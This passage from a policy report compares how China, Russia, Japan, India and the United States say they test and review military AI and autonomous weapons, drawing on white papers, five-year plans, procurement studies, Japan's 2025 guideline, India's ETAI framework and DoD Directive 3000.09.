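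The information office also writes that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but the same sentence continues that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with "global military revolution trends". English readers will probably take "military intelligence" to mean spying, but it almost certainly translates 智能化, intelligentization. Beijing therefore publicly said, in its main arms control text, that it was pursuing the kind of modernisation its critics accuse it of hiding.

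The closest thing to a testing requirement comes a sentence later, where China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism". The white paper doesn't specify whether the PLA has such a system, and it gives no office, date or standard for one.

The Takshashila Institution says the white paper addresses both the major powers and the developing countries of the "Global South". Much of the section on military AI is about access to technology because it is meant for developing countries as well. The information office opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which in practice means American export controls, and presents access for peaceful purposes as every country's right. China also has its own interest in access, since Probasco and colleagues found the PLA asking suppliers for advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

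### What China tells its own officials

China's five-year plans are written for its own officials. They set targets and broader goals for ministries and lower levels of government, in defence as well as the economy, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress. The current plan says that it sets out the state's strategic intentions (阐明国家战略意图) and the government's priorities. An official who ignores a five-year plan takes a career risk that ignoring a position paper for Geneva does not carry.

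Under the previous five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, the PLA was to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". The current plan has two chapters on defence, under a heading about reaching the goals for the PLA's 2027 centenary on schedule. Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, thinks the current plan confirms the PLA's direction.

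According to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, China's plan mentions unmanned and intelligent warfare, data resources and an intelligentized military system under the heading "accelerating the construction of advanced combat forces" (加快先进战斗力建设), all for the first time in a five-year plan under Xi. The plan also calls for better "green channels" (绿色通道), which speed up the transfer of civilian technology into military use. Tang's account doesn't mention testing, reliability or human control.

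With only two chapters of the five-year plan to work with, the leadership chose to emphasise speed and combat power. The absence of test procedures doesn't prove that the PLA neglects them, since a plan that also covers subjects from landfill to grain reserves has little room for such detail.

Tang also doubts that the earlier plans worked. Beijing has promoted civilian participation in military programmes for years, and the planners would hardly need fast lanes if the ordinary route were open. They have now backed the plan with regulations, including rules on military theory that took effect on 1 March 2026. These rules contain metrics for contributions to combat effectiveness. As in the Pentagon, officials are more likely to be measured on usefulness in war than on how often a system fails.

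Officers have been more open about the goal. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, called intelligentization a chance for "弯道超车" ("overtaking on a bend"). Chinese officials use this racing metaphor for industries in which a newcomer can pass the leader when the technology changes. The metaphor is hard to reconcile with the claim that China isn't in a race, although hoping to overtake the United States doesn't necessarily mean seeking "absolute" advantage.

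### What Chinese military authors worry about

Not all Chinese specialists share Liu's confidence. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and 12 came from civilian universities. The army, the defence industry or other state bodies ran more than three-quarters of the journals.

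Chinese authors worry a great deal about the lack of data for military AI. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy add that the military still keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it.

Suppose the navy trains a program to tell warships from fishing boats, using pictures from its own exercises. In those pictures, the sea is fairly empty and every ship is where the organisers put it. In a war over Taiwan, the strait might be full of ferries, trawlers and decoys. Some writers warn that military and civilian ships are hard to tell apart in such crowded waters. Others argue that even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly because of confusion and enemy deception.

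The second set of concerns is about opaque models. Several authors describe machine learning as a "black box" that nobody can properly explain or predict, and warn against using it in nuclear command or early warning. Some doubt that people can fully control AI systems. A few raise the more practical concern that soldiers may not use a system they don't trust. Later writing on generative AI raises similar concerns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* cites articles in PLA media that call the "availability and interpretability" of data poor, and reports that PLA writers repeatedly stress the need for a human in the loop.

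Testing might resolve some of these doubts, but the authors think China's testing is weak too. They complain about high costs and missing standards, and point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. They want standard datasets for evaluating missiles that use AI, dedicated ranges for unmanned equipment, and tests of each component before the army links them into larger systems, all of which would be familiar to a British or American test engineer.

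The Chinese papers' discussion of communications is the most awkward for China's diplomats. A person can halt a drone only if the order reaches it, and the papers predict that enemy jamming will cut many links. Some propose better networks, while others propose more autonomous drones that can keep operating without a link. If the PLA chooses more autonomy, "human suspension at any time" will fail in the kind of war it is preparing for.

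These articles have limits as evidence. Many of the writers have no access to secret programmes, and those who do would not describe them in a journal. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of a weakness. This is reasonable, but it may count some routine calls for research as admissions of weakness. Censorship has the opposite effect, because it keeps some weaknesses out of print. The articles are also at least four years old, and their description of AI as good only for narrow, clearly bounded tasks is out of date. The concerns they raise about combat data and unexplained decisions are still more relevant.

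These writers generally favour building the new systems and are not calling for restraint, because they consider such systems the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Most believe the United States is ahead, and many doubt that the AI works yet.

### What the army has tried to buy

Procurement notices are better evidence of priorities than speeches because someone has to budget for them. Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model's help, and read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

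They found experiments in every domain. The army asked for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, algorithms to pick out submarines in sonar data, and tools to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. One notice described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. In another, the army asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of fake samples.

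Many notices set deadlines of three to six months and offered fairly little money, which suggests prototypes and quick trials. None was for a major weapons system. Short trials can be good for safety if the army uses them to find faults and drops what fails, but they can also leave no time for serious tests. The notices don't show whether any product worked or entered service, so the researchers cannot tell which happened.

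Many of the notices were for systems that advise commanders. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA may want these systems partly because its leaders don't trust their officers' judgement. That motive would be in tension with China's diplomatic position on human control, which is a safeguard only if the human is willing and able to overrule the machine. An army that buys the machine to make up for weak officers has reason to discourage them from overruling it.

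A serious weakness of the study is that outsiders can't easily check its quotations, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld citations to individual documents due to their sensitivity. The researchers also didn't count notices by type, so they can only say "many" or "several" rather than give numbers. The dataset also leaves out classified material, where weapons requirements would most likely appear.

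A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract, but established suppliers still lead, with state-owned companies and defence research bodies taking eleven of the top fifteen places. This supports Tang's suspicion that civilian firms still find it hard to win military work.

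### Russia's two texts

Russia publishes less than China, and its main AI document, the national AI strategy, barely covers the armed forces. President Putin approved the strategy by decree in October 2019 and amended it in February 2024. It covers the period to 2030 and deals mostly with research, computing power, training and the use of AI in the economy. It lists national security among its aims but sets out no military programme.

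The strategy's safety principles rule out using AI to harm citizens deliberately and aim to prevent or minimise other harmful effects. The 2024 amendments added a definition of "trusted" AI (доверенные технологии), which must meet standards of *bezopasnost* (safety or security) and exclude the possibility of harm to people. The definition presumably wasn't meant to cover weapons, since no weapon could meet the second requirement.

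The defence ministry's concept of 2022 is about weapons. Foreigners know it mainly through papers that Russian diplomats have given to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, so its public version has already passed through the hands of people whose job is negotiation. Russia accepts there that people must keep control of such weapons and that responsibility stays with those who order their use. It then lists ways to keep control:

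- making systems more reliable and resistant to faults
- limiting their targets, and the time and area in which they operate
- keeping the ability to intervene and switch them off
- testing them in realistic conditions
- letting only trained people operate them

This list is sensible and more practical than the Chinese position paper. A test engineer could turn most of it into requirements. But Russia treats the items as optional. It insists that each state choose its own forms of human control and opposes new binding limits. The public papers set no failure rates, name no test authority and don't explain what happens to a weapon that does badly in trials.

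Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a check on these promises. If the reports are right that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians there in July 2026, either the limits on targets and areas failed or nobody applied them. A single case can't show which, but it does show that a state can publish reasonable controls and still field a weapon that kills civilians.

Russia's diplomatic and military sources also differ on AI, but the difference is smaller and harder to see than in China's. Russia has published no military plan for AI to compare with its diplomats' papers, and outsiders have no collection of Russian procurement notices like the one they have for China. The rest of the argument is therefore mostly about China.

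### Deception, division of labour or disagreement?

The simplest explanation is that the diplomatic texts are a cover story. The Takshashila Institution leans towards this view, arguing that "human control" will probably come to mean a person supervising an automated attack rather than approving each strike. Mokry is more cautious but expects Beijing to avoid constraints on its own behaviour. China gains from looking responsible, especially among developing countries whose votes it wants at the UN.

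Beijing is better described as selective than deceptive. It puts the reassuring parts of its policy in the documents that foreigners are most likely to read, but it also advertised publicly for deepfake systems and satellite-tracking algorithms, and announced its pursuit of intelligentization in an arms control paper. China's promises are also so loose that it hardly needs to break them. Supervision from a distance would arguably count as human control under British policy too, because that policy lets people exercise control through limits they set beforehand.

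A second explanation is that different offices have different jobs. The foreign ministry negotiates, the planners set priorities and the army buys equipment, and each writes for its own readers. This explains the tone of the texts well, including Russia's, without assuming a conspiracy. It can't explain what happens when those jobs conflict. For example, a commander may want a drone that will finish its mission after losing contact, when the foreign ministry has told the UN that people will always be able to stop such a drone. The commander would probably prevail, because the ministry has no authority over the army.

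The third possibility is that Chinese officials and experts really disagree. The best evidence for this is Bresnick's articles and more recent academic work. In *PLA Watch*, Morris, Gao and Cheng summarise a December 2025 Chinese article that argues, based on the war in Ukraine, that AI weapons blur responsibility and undermine the ethics of just war. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has since published a warning about AI that escapes human constraints.

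Many of the doubters, however, publish in the army's own journals, so the disagreement is not between diplomats and soldiers. They mostly accept the goal of intelligentization and argue about when the technology will be ready. Bresnick makes no claim about their influence, and even a genuine debate among specialists can have no effect.

The present evidence suggests that the division of labour explains most of the gap. There is also real disagreement, largely about timing and trust, and outright deception is the least necessary of the three explanations. This ranking could easily be wrong, because a government with a cover story would publish much the same documents as one with a division of labour.

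We could distinguish between these explanations with evidence about cases where keeping a promise requires giving something up. One such case is a drone that loses its link to its operator. Engineers have to decide in advance whether it returns home, circles, or continues the attack, and the army has to write that choice into a specification. If PLA specifications required a reliable way to halt the weapon and a safe response to jamming, the diplomats' promise would have reached the people who build weapons. If the specifications ruled these out while diplomats knowingly went on promising "human suspension at any time", the promise would be deceptive.

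If the doubters were having an effect, the test standards and datasets they asked for should begin to appear in regulations and contracts, and some systems should be delayed or cancelled for failing trials. If their articles stopped appearing while purchases continued at the same pace, the leadership would probably have decided against them.

Researchers could already count how many of the 9,000 notices in Georgetown's database require a stop function, a stated failure rate or an independent test. A high count would be the first public sign that the PLA applies to its own purchases the safeguards China's diplomats recommend to other countries. Because the notices leave out the most sensitive weapons, a low count would prove little.

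## What checks do Japan and India require before military AI is fielded?

Japan's published rules include a point at which officials must cancel a weapon project because of how it would use AI, and outsiders can find no equivalent in the Chinese army's papers. India has published less, but it too has a procedure as well as principles. Both states face a stronger China, and India also faces Pakistan. In some versions of the race model, weak competitors cut safety the most, so Japan and India are a good test of whether a state that fears falling behind will still write rules that could slow it down.

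### Why Japan is in a hurry

Japan's Ministry of Defense published the country's first policy on defence AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (roughly, "Basic Policy on Promoting the Use of AI"), in 2024. The ministry notes that the United States is considering AI for command and control, and that China is reportedly using it to strengthen its unmanned forces. It hopes AI will help the Self-Defense Forces adapt to changes in warfare and do more with fewer people as Japan's population shrinks and ages.

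The ministry's one-page overview of the policy lists seven priority fields: detecting and identifying targets, intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned equipment, cybersecurity and office work. Officials should start from a concrete problem and ask whether AI would help. AI is only to support human judgement, and people must stay involved. But the ministry tells staff not to confine themselves to the seven fields, because trying things out is important.

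Adopting AI to make up for a shortage of people is hard to reconcile with a policy of human involvement, because supervision takes people. The forces save very few staff if each operator watches one drone. They save many more if each operator watches ten, but the operator then has only a few seconds for each picture.

The ministry has also set up a research institute modelled partly on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, expects the institute to speed up AI adoption.

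### How Japan sorts and reviews a system

Japan's Ministry of Defense set out its checks in June 2025 in the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*. The guideline covers machine-learning software in equipment under development, mainly prototypes.

Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any "functions possessing destructive capability" in the system the equipment belongs to. If it doesn't, they class the project as low-risk and it skips the formal reviews. The project office mostly does its own assessment at progress meetings, using the same technical checklist that reviewers use for weapons.

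The ministry's wording of this test is stricter than the version reported in the press. *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes high-risk weapons as those in which AI can identify a target and attack it immediately, and low-risk weapons as those that involve human judgement in the attack. Under the ministry's wording, a missile whose AI picks out ships cannot count as low-risk, even if an officer approves every launch.

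Japan's defence ministry requires a legal and policy review before starting any AI project that isn't low-risk. Legal experts and the responsible offices meet with the project team and ask whether the planned weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and allow for precautions before an attack. They also ask whether it leaves room for "an appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command. The ministry won't develop an autonomous lethal weapon that works "completely without human involvement", and it cancels any project the reviewers find ineligible.

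A project that passes becomes high-risk and faces a series of technical reviews, for example before work begins, before design approval, before testing and before operation. Ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI carry them out and ask outside experts for advice when necessary. They check seven requirements:

- clear human responsibility
- operators who understand the system
- fairness
- transparency
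- reliability
- safety
- compliance with the law

The questions on reliability, for instance, include whether the team has used several metrics and considered data that simulates the operating environment. Those on operator understanding include what will stop people from relying on the system too much.

The ministry doesn't specify what happens to a prototype that fails a technical review, though it probably goes back to its engineers. Nor does the ministry specify failure rates. A system has to operate at "acceptable levels", and the reviewers decide what is acceptable.

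The guideline has no waiver clause, but its wording may let projects depart from it without one. The ministry writes that project teams "should comply with" the guideline, but says in the conclusion that it will design each project "flexibly". It treats projects already under way in June 2025 case by case, and it left the details of the review bodies to separate rules.

The Japan Times raises two further problems. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about data they consider their intellectual property. The second problem may be worse, because reviewers who can't see the training images can't check, for example, whether the contractor photographed all its tanks in a desert.

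In an appendix, Japan's defence ministry recommends a toolkit for responsible AI published by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). One tool shows how uncertain a model becomes when its input is unlike its training data, and another attacks the model as an enemy might. Some of the other tools are poorly suited to weapons. Two fairness tools test for discrimination by attributes such as race and gender, but a drone that labels vehicles is more likely to be biased towards one season or type of terrain. The CDAO has since shifted its priorities towards speed, but most of the tools are open-source, so Japan can keep using them.

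### India's framework and whether it binds anyone

On 17 October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. In the official announcement (DRDO, 2024), Chauhan called trustworthy AI an urgent need because recent conflicts have shown how AI is changing war, and said the systems must also withstand enemy attacks. Kamat called reliability and robustness essential to prevent "mission failures and unintended consequences".

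ETAI is based on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. A set of criteria is used to judge whether a system meets them, and separate guidelines give developers specific measures for meeting the criteria. The announcement doesn't list the criteria or give any pass marks. A hypothetical criterion might be that a classifier still recognises tanks under netting, and the matching measure might be to train and test it on pictures of tanks under netting.

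DRDO describes the framework as risk-based, which suggests stricter checks for more dangerous systems. But the announcement doesn't describe risk classes or review meetings, or name anyone who can stop a project.

India's framework does not seem to be compulsory. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an Indian air-power think tank, Gowri (2025) finds that the country's defence AI governance "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". It relies on internal practice, so developers who ignore it face no penalty. The law firm JSA also says the framework is not legally enforceable and reports that experts want a regulator for defence AI.

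Gowri puts too much weight on legislation. Like ETAI, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, yet it binds officials. India could issue a similar order for ETAI or write the framework into its contracts. The defence ministry's acquisition procedure already has a chapter on AI projects, but the revision Gowri describes dates from April 2024, six months before ETAI.

India is in a hurry to field military AI mostly because of its rivalries with China and Pakistan. Grantland and colleagues write that Indian planners want AI to help them manage both at once. During a crisis with Pakistan in 2025, Indian forces reportedly used AI to combine sensor data and to identify and rank threats in real time. So India was apparently using AI for targeting within about a year of launching ETAI. Senior officers have argued that the armed forces should test AI as rigorously as conventional weapons,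 but it isn't clear whether the systems used in 2025 went through an ETAI evaluation first.

Slow procurement adds to the pressure. India's air chief, A.P. Singh, argued in July 2026 that delays in buying equipment weaken deterrence, according to Dilawar Singh's *Technology Delayed Is Technology Denied* (2026). Gowri similarly complains that computer hardware can be out of date by the time it arrives.

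Some of the delay comes from testing. In October 2024 the ministry was considering a single body for testing military aircraft, drones and airborne weapons, according to a press report that DRDO circulated with the ETAI announcement. Several organisations shared that work, and their ground and air trials were slow. Merging them could save months without dropping any tests, which is much safer than granting waivers to save time.

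### What changed in 2026

Neither state appears to have revised its procedure in 2026. In March, Yamaguchi (2026) still described the 2024 policy and 2025 guideline as Japan's framework. In October, an Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that India had a domestic framework for evaluating trustworthy defence AI, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

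But the pressure to adopt AI has grown in both countries. Japan's government expects to revise its three main security documents by the end of the year. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi said in May that the revised documents would explicitly include the Self-Defense Forces' use of AI, which he considers necessary for fast decisions (Washinmura's *Japanese Government to Explicitly Include AI Use in Self-Defense Forces* (2026)).

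Japan's defence ministry has also begun to worry about keeping up with the United States, its ally. It studied the American campaign against Iran, in which AI helped to choose targets and means of attack, and concluded that Japan should make maximum use of AI while keeping humans involved. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), an official warned that the two countries would find it hard to cooperate if Japan's forces couldn't keep pace. Japan would therefore want to match American speed even if China slowed down.

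India's change was bigger than Japan's. *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026) reports that a new AI policy for all three Indian services "formally embraces" lethal autonomous weapons, along with drone swarms and AI for cyber operations, while retaining "meaningful human oversight". Mondaq's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026) counts more than 75 active military AI projects and notes that a parliamentary committee has confirmed that India is researching lethal autonomous weapons.

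*Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose's review of the services' policy paper, praises that paper's attention to oversight and accountability but finds little detail in it on timelines, budgets or measurable performance. India has widened what its forces may build, but as far as the public record shows, it has not made its checks any firmer.

In October the Integrated Defence Staff, which wrote the policy, also signed an agreement covering decision support with the Indian AI company Sarvam (Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026)). Contracts under that agreement would be a convenient place to make ETAI compulsory.

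### One drone in two countries

Suppose a company in Japan and another in India develop the same unarmed surveillance drone. Its software labels vehicles in the video as tanks, lorries or ambulances. In early trials, it mistakes one ambulance in twenty for a military lorry, and it does worse in snow.

In Japan, the checks depend on where the drone's labels go. If they appear only on an analyst's screen, the drone is probably low-risk and the project office does its own assessment. This means that an office that is behind schedule decides whether its own drone's snow problem is serious. If the drone sends its labels straight to a missile battery as targets, the AI's output affects a destructive function, so the project must pass the legal and policy review and then the technical reviews.

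The difficulty is deciding which equipment belongs to the same system. If the analyst read the drone's coordinates over the radio to the same battery, the ambulance would be in just as much danger. A team in a hurry has a reason to treat the drone and the battery as separate systems, and the Japanese guideline doesn't clearly prevent this.

An Indian evaluator using ETAI would examine the classifier's reliability and robustness whether or not the drone was connected to a weapon, and so should notice the snow problem. The evaluator would also consider privacy, which matters because the drone films border villages. Japan's seven technical requirements do not include privacy.

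But ETAI's five principles don't include human control or compliance with the laws of war. An evaluator could approve the classifier without asking whether it should be choosing targets for missiles. India may well ask that question elsewhere, since it promises oversight in its new policy, but the public accounts don't link the policy to a review that can stop a project. The army could apparently buy the drone even if the evaluator objected to its performance in snow.

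| The drone | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Sends labels to an analyst | Low-risk; the project office assesses itself | ETAI evaluation, if the developer or buyer chooses it |
| Sends targets to a missile battery | Legal and policy review, then technical reviews | ETAI evaluation, perhaps a stricter one |
| Attacks with no human involvement | The ministry cancels the project | The 2026 policy accepts autonomous weapons with "meaningful human oversight" |
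| Fails in snow | Reviewers or the project office decide what is acceptable | No published pass mark or power to refuse |

The two countries differ most if the company adds a warhead and lets the drone attack on its own. Japan's reviewers would have to reject the design before anyone built a prototype. India's new policy accepts lethal autonomous weapons as a category, so the question there would be what counts as meaningful oversight. The difference is smaller if a commander limits the drone to one valley for one hour. Japanese reviewers might accept that as an appropriate level of human judgement, and Indian officers might consider it meaningful oversight.

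Japan's procedure is stricter on paper, but it applies only to equipment under development. If the ministry bought the finished drone from a foreign supplier, there would be no Japanese research project to review. The procedure also wouldn't cover a new version of the classifier that the supplier sent a year later, when the unit flying the drone would be responsible for managing the risk. Japan is short of both time and soldiers, so buying a finished drone is an obvious shortcut, but it would avoid the only review that can cancel a project.

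## Are testing promises backed by binding rules, staff and money?

Japan's strongest check, a review that can cancel a weapon project, doesn't apply when the ministry buys a finished drone abroad. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them, however it acquires them. But since 2025 the Pentagon has made cuts to the independent office meant to check the test results. Britain's rules also bind its ministry, but much less public evidence is available about the staff and money behind them.

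### Which weapons need senior approval?

The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select targets itself once someone has activated it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not.

Suppose an American unit puts a warhead on the drone that labels vehicles. If an operator picks out a column of tanks on a screen and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. If the operator sends it up a valley to attack any T-72 tank it finds, the drone is autonomous, and three senior officials have to approve it.

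| System | Do the directive's testing rules apply? | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that labels vehicles | No | No |
| AI that attacks computer networks | No | No |
| Drone that attacks a tank column an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a base or crewed ship | Yes | No |
| Drone that looks for one model of tank and attacks it | Yes | Before development and before fielding |
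| The same drone with a substantially different algorithm | Yes | Both approvals again, if the change goes beyond the earlier ones |

The gun is exempt from approval because nobody could authorize each shot in time during a mass attack. An operator must supervise it, and it may fire only at equipment, such as missiles and drones. A supervised gun that selects people as targets would need approval.

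The directive's exclusion of cyber weapons is a bigger gap, and it has widened since 2023 as AI models have become much better at finding flaws in code. The directive also leaves out early research. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that it did not cover the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense describes as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. He added that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

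A unit can't avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype, because the department counts a prototype as fielded once troops can use it in operations. During a war, though, it may be hard to tell an operation from a field experiment.

### What do the reviewers have to see?

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the drone before development begins. There is little to test at this point, so they mostly examine the design and the plans for testing it. They must verify, for example, that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it has to break off or get new instructions from its operator.

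For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials look for results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, so trials of the drone should probably include jamming and tanks hidden under netting. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The reviewers also check that trained operators can switch its functions on and off, that the legal review is complete, and that somebody will monitor the weapon as conditions change.

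Semi-autonomous weapons and defensive guns are exempt from the senior review but still need realistic testing, however the department buys them. Later software changes also need tests to confirm they haven't weakened critical safety features, which will be hard in the 30 days that Pete Hegseth allows between a commercial model's release and its deployment. A substantially different algorithm can also trigger a new senior review, but only if it falls outside what officials approved before, so a programme manager who starts with a broad approval may be able to replace the model repeatedly without another review.

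The department requires its tests to meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of hitting the wrong target or of an outsider interfering with the weapon, but it doesn't set a pass mark. A sliding scale makes sense, since a large bomb should have to meet a higher standard than a jammer. However, it leaves three officials to decide whether recognising 95 tanks in 100 is good enough, and the directive doesn't require them to publish their decision. In 2023 the department told its research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though the directive itself contains none.

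### Who can skip the review?

The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. An under secretary who expects the other two reviewers to reject a weapon can therefore ask the deputy secretary to bypass them. The department doesn't define urgent need or put a time limit on waivers.

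This waiver covers only the senior review, but it still weakens the tests because no senior official then has to look at the results before troops get the weapon. The waiver board that Hegseth set up in January can apparently waive the testing rules too, unless a statute requires them.

Congress has responded mainly with reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary must now notify Congress of any waiver under the directive, report changes to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for them. The secretary must also send the defence committees a report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These duties make it riskier for officials to grant a waiver quietly, but they don't give Congress a veto, and voters may never see the notifications.

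### What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

Under the directive, the department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase, the best known in the directive, doesn't require a human to approve each strike, though many people think it does.

The rule covers a weapon's design, and so what the weapon lets people do. It concerns judgement over the use of force in general, which the Congressional Research Service explains means human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon and does not require manual control. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

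In the valley example, a commander who has learned what the drone can and can't do might exercise judgement by choosing the place, the time and the type of tank. The drone could then find and destroy a tank without anyone approving that attack.

There are good military reasons for this flexibility, but it makes the commander's judgement only as good as the test results. If the drone confuses ambulances with lorries in snow and nobody has tested it in snow, even a careful commander may use it in a snowy valley where there are many ambulances.

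The department's account of the rule is misleading. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told NOTUS that the directive upholds a long-standing practice of keeping a human operator "in the loop" whenever the armed forces use autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service uses "human in the loop" to describe semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets. The directive exists largely to govern weapons that can work without that person. The official may have meant only that some human is always responsible, which is closer to the directive's text but much less reassuring.

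### Has the update appeared?

In June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 version of the directive, but it does not appear to have published a new one by early December. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the revision would change or whether the Pentagon has finished it privately.

Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Horowitz had said the 2023 revision was due to a general rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. A ten-year cycle is far too slow for AI, and Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that even a new policy would be out of date after six months. An annual review would let officials add tests for new kinds of failure, but it would also let them remove tests that get in the way.

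Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week of Trump's order. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Gallego (2026) questions whether 90 days is enough time to analyse how changes could endanger American troops, and warns of friendly fire and civilian deaths if the department weakens its reviews.

Gallego's most original argument is that the United States fights from other countries' territory, and a government whose citizens die in an accident with an American drone might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could try to cause such an accident, for example by feeding false signals to a drone that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. He offers no evidence that anyone is planning this, and asks whether the department has studied it. The argument is still useful because it makes testing part of winning, the aim Hegseth cares about most.

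Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. The questions cover friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians in host countries and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has its own staff to prevent such harm. He had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after writing, and the department doesn't appear to have published a reply since. The statement about humans in the loop is the closest thing to a public answer, but it doesn't address testing.

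Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. Soldiers want weapons that work, but the V-22 Osprey's managers presumably did too, and they still cut most of a dangerous set of tests to meet a funding deadline.

An update could also close a gap in the directive, which leaves out software that isn't part of a weapon, such as a program that only recommends targets to a planning staff. NOTUS goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover AI or how to test it, because the department requires "rigorous" tests of the AI inside weapons. CSIS would extend the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system to a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. That change could bring the planning software under the directive.

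The Pentagon has been more punctual about fielding drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Under a 30 November memo, the department should name its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command running in an initial form by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the laws the command needs, Hegseth is expected under the memo to delegate "available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent lists is about testing.

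### What would the Senate committee put into law?

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make much of the directive a matter of law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text that the committee approved on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill for 2027. It would write the existing review process into statute and set criteria for TEVV. It would also add several requirements for the weapons themselves:

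- Operators must be able to supervise a system and stop it.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must let people take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of how it selected its targets.

The department would also have to keep a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most valuable requirement, because near misses are more common than disasters and engineers can learn from them, such as when a drone locks onto a school bus and then loses it. Commanders will be reluctant to report near misses if doing so can hurt their careers, so the repository would need rules that protect honest reporting.

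The fail-safe rule is harder to apply when the enemy has jammed a drone's radio link. Engineers would need to build in a safe response, such as breaking off the attack. The 2023 directive already requires a similar response when a weapon can't stay within its commander's limits.

Moving the review into law would matter even if its wording stayed the same, because Hegseth's waiver board can't waive statutory requirements. According to Liang, the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so it isn't trying to slow the Pentagon down. Its proposal keeps the vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it explains the phrase more fully than the directive does. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

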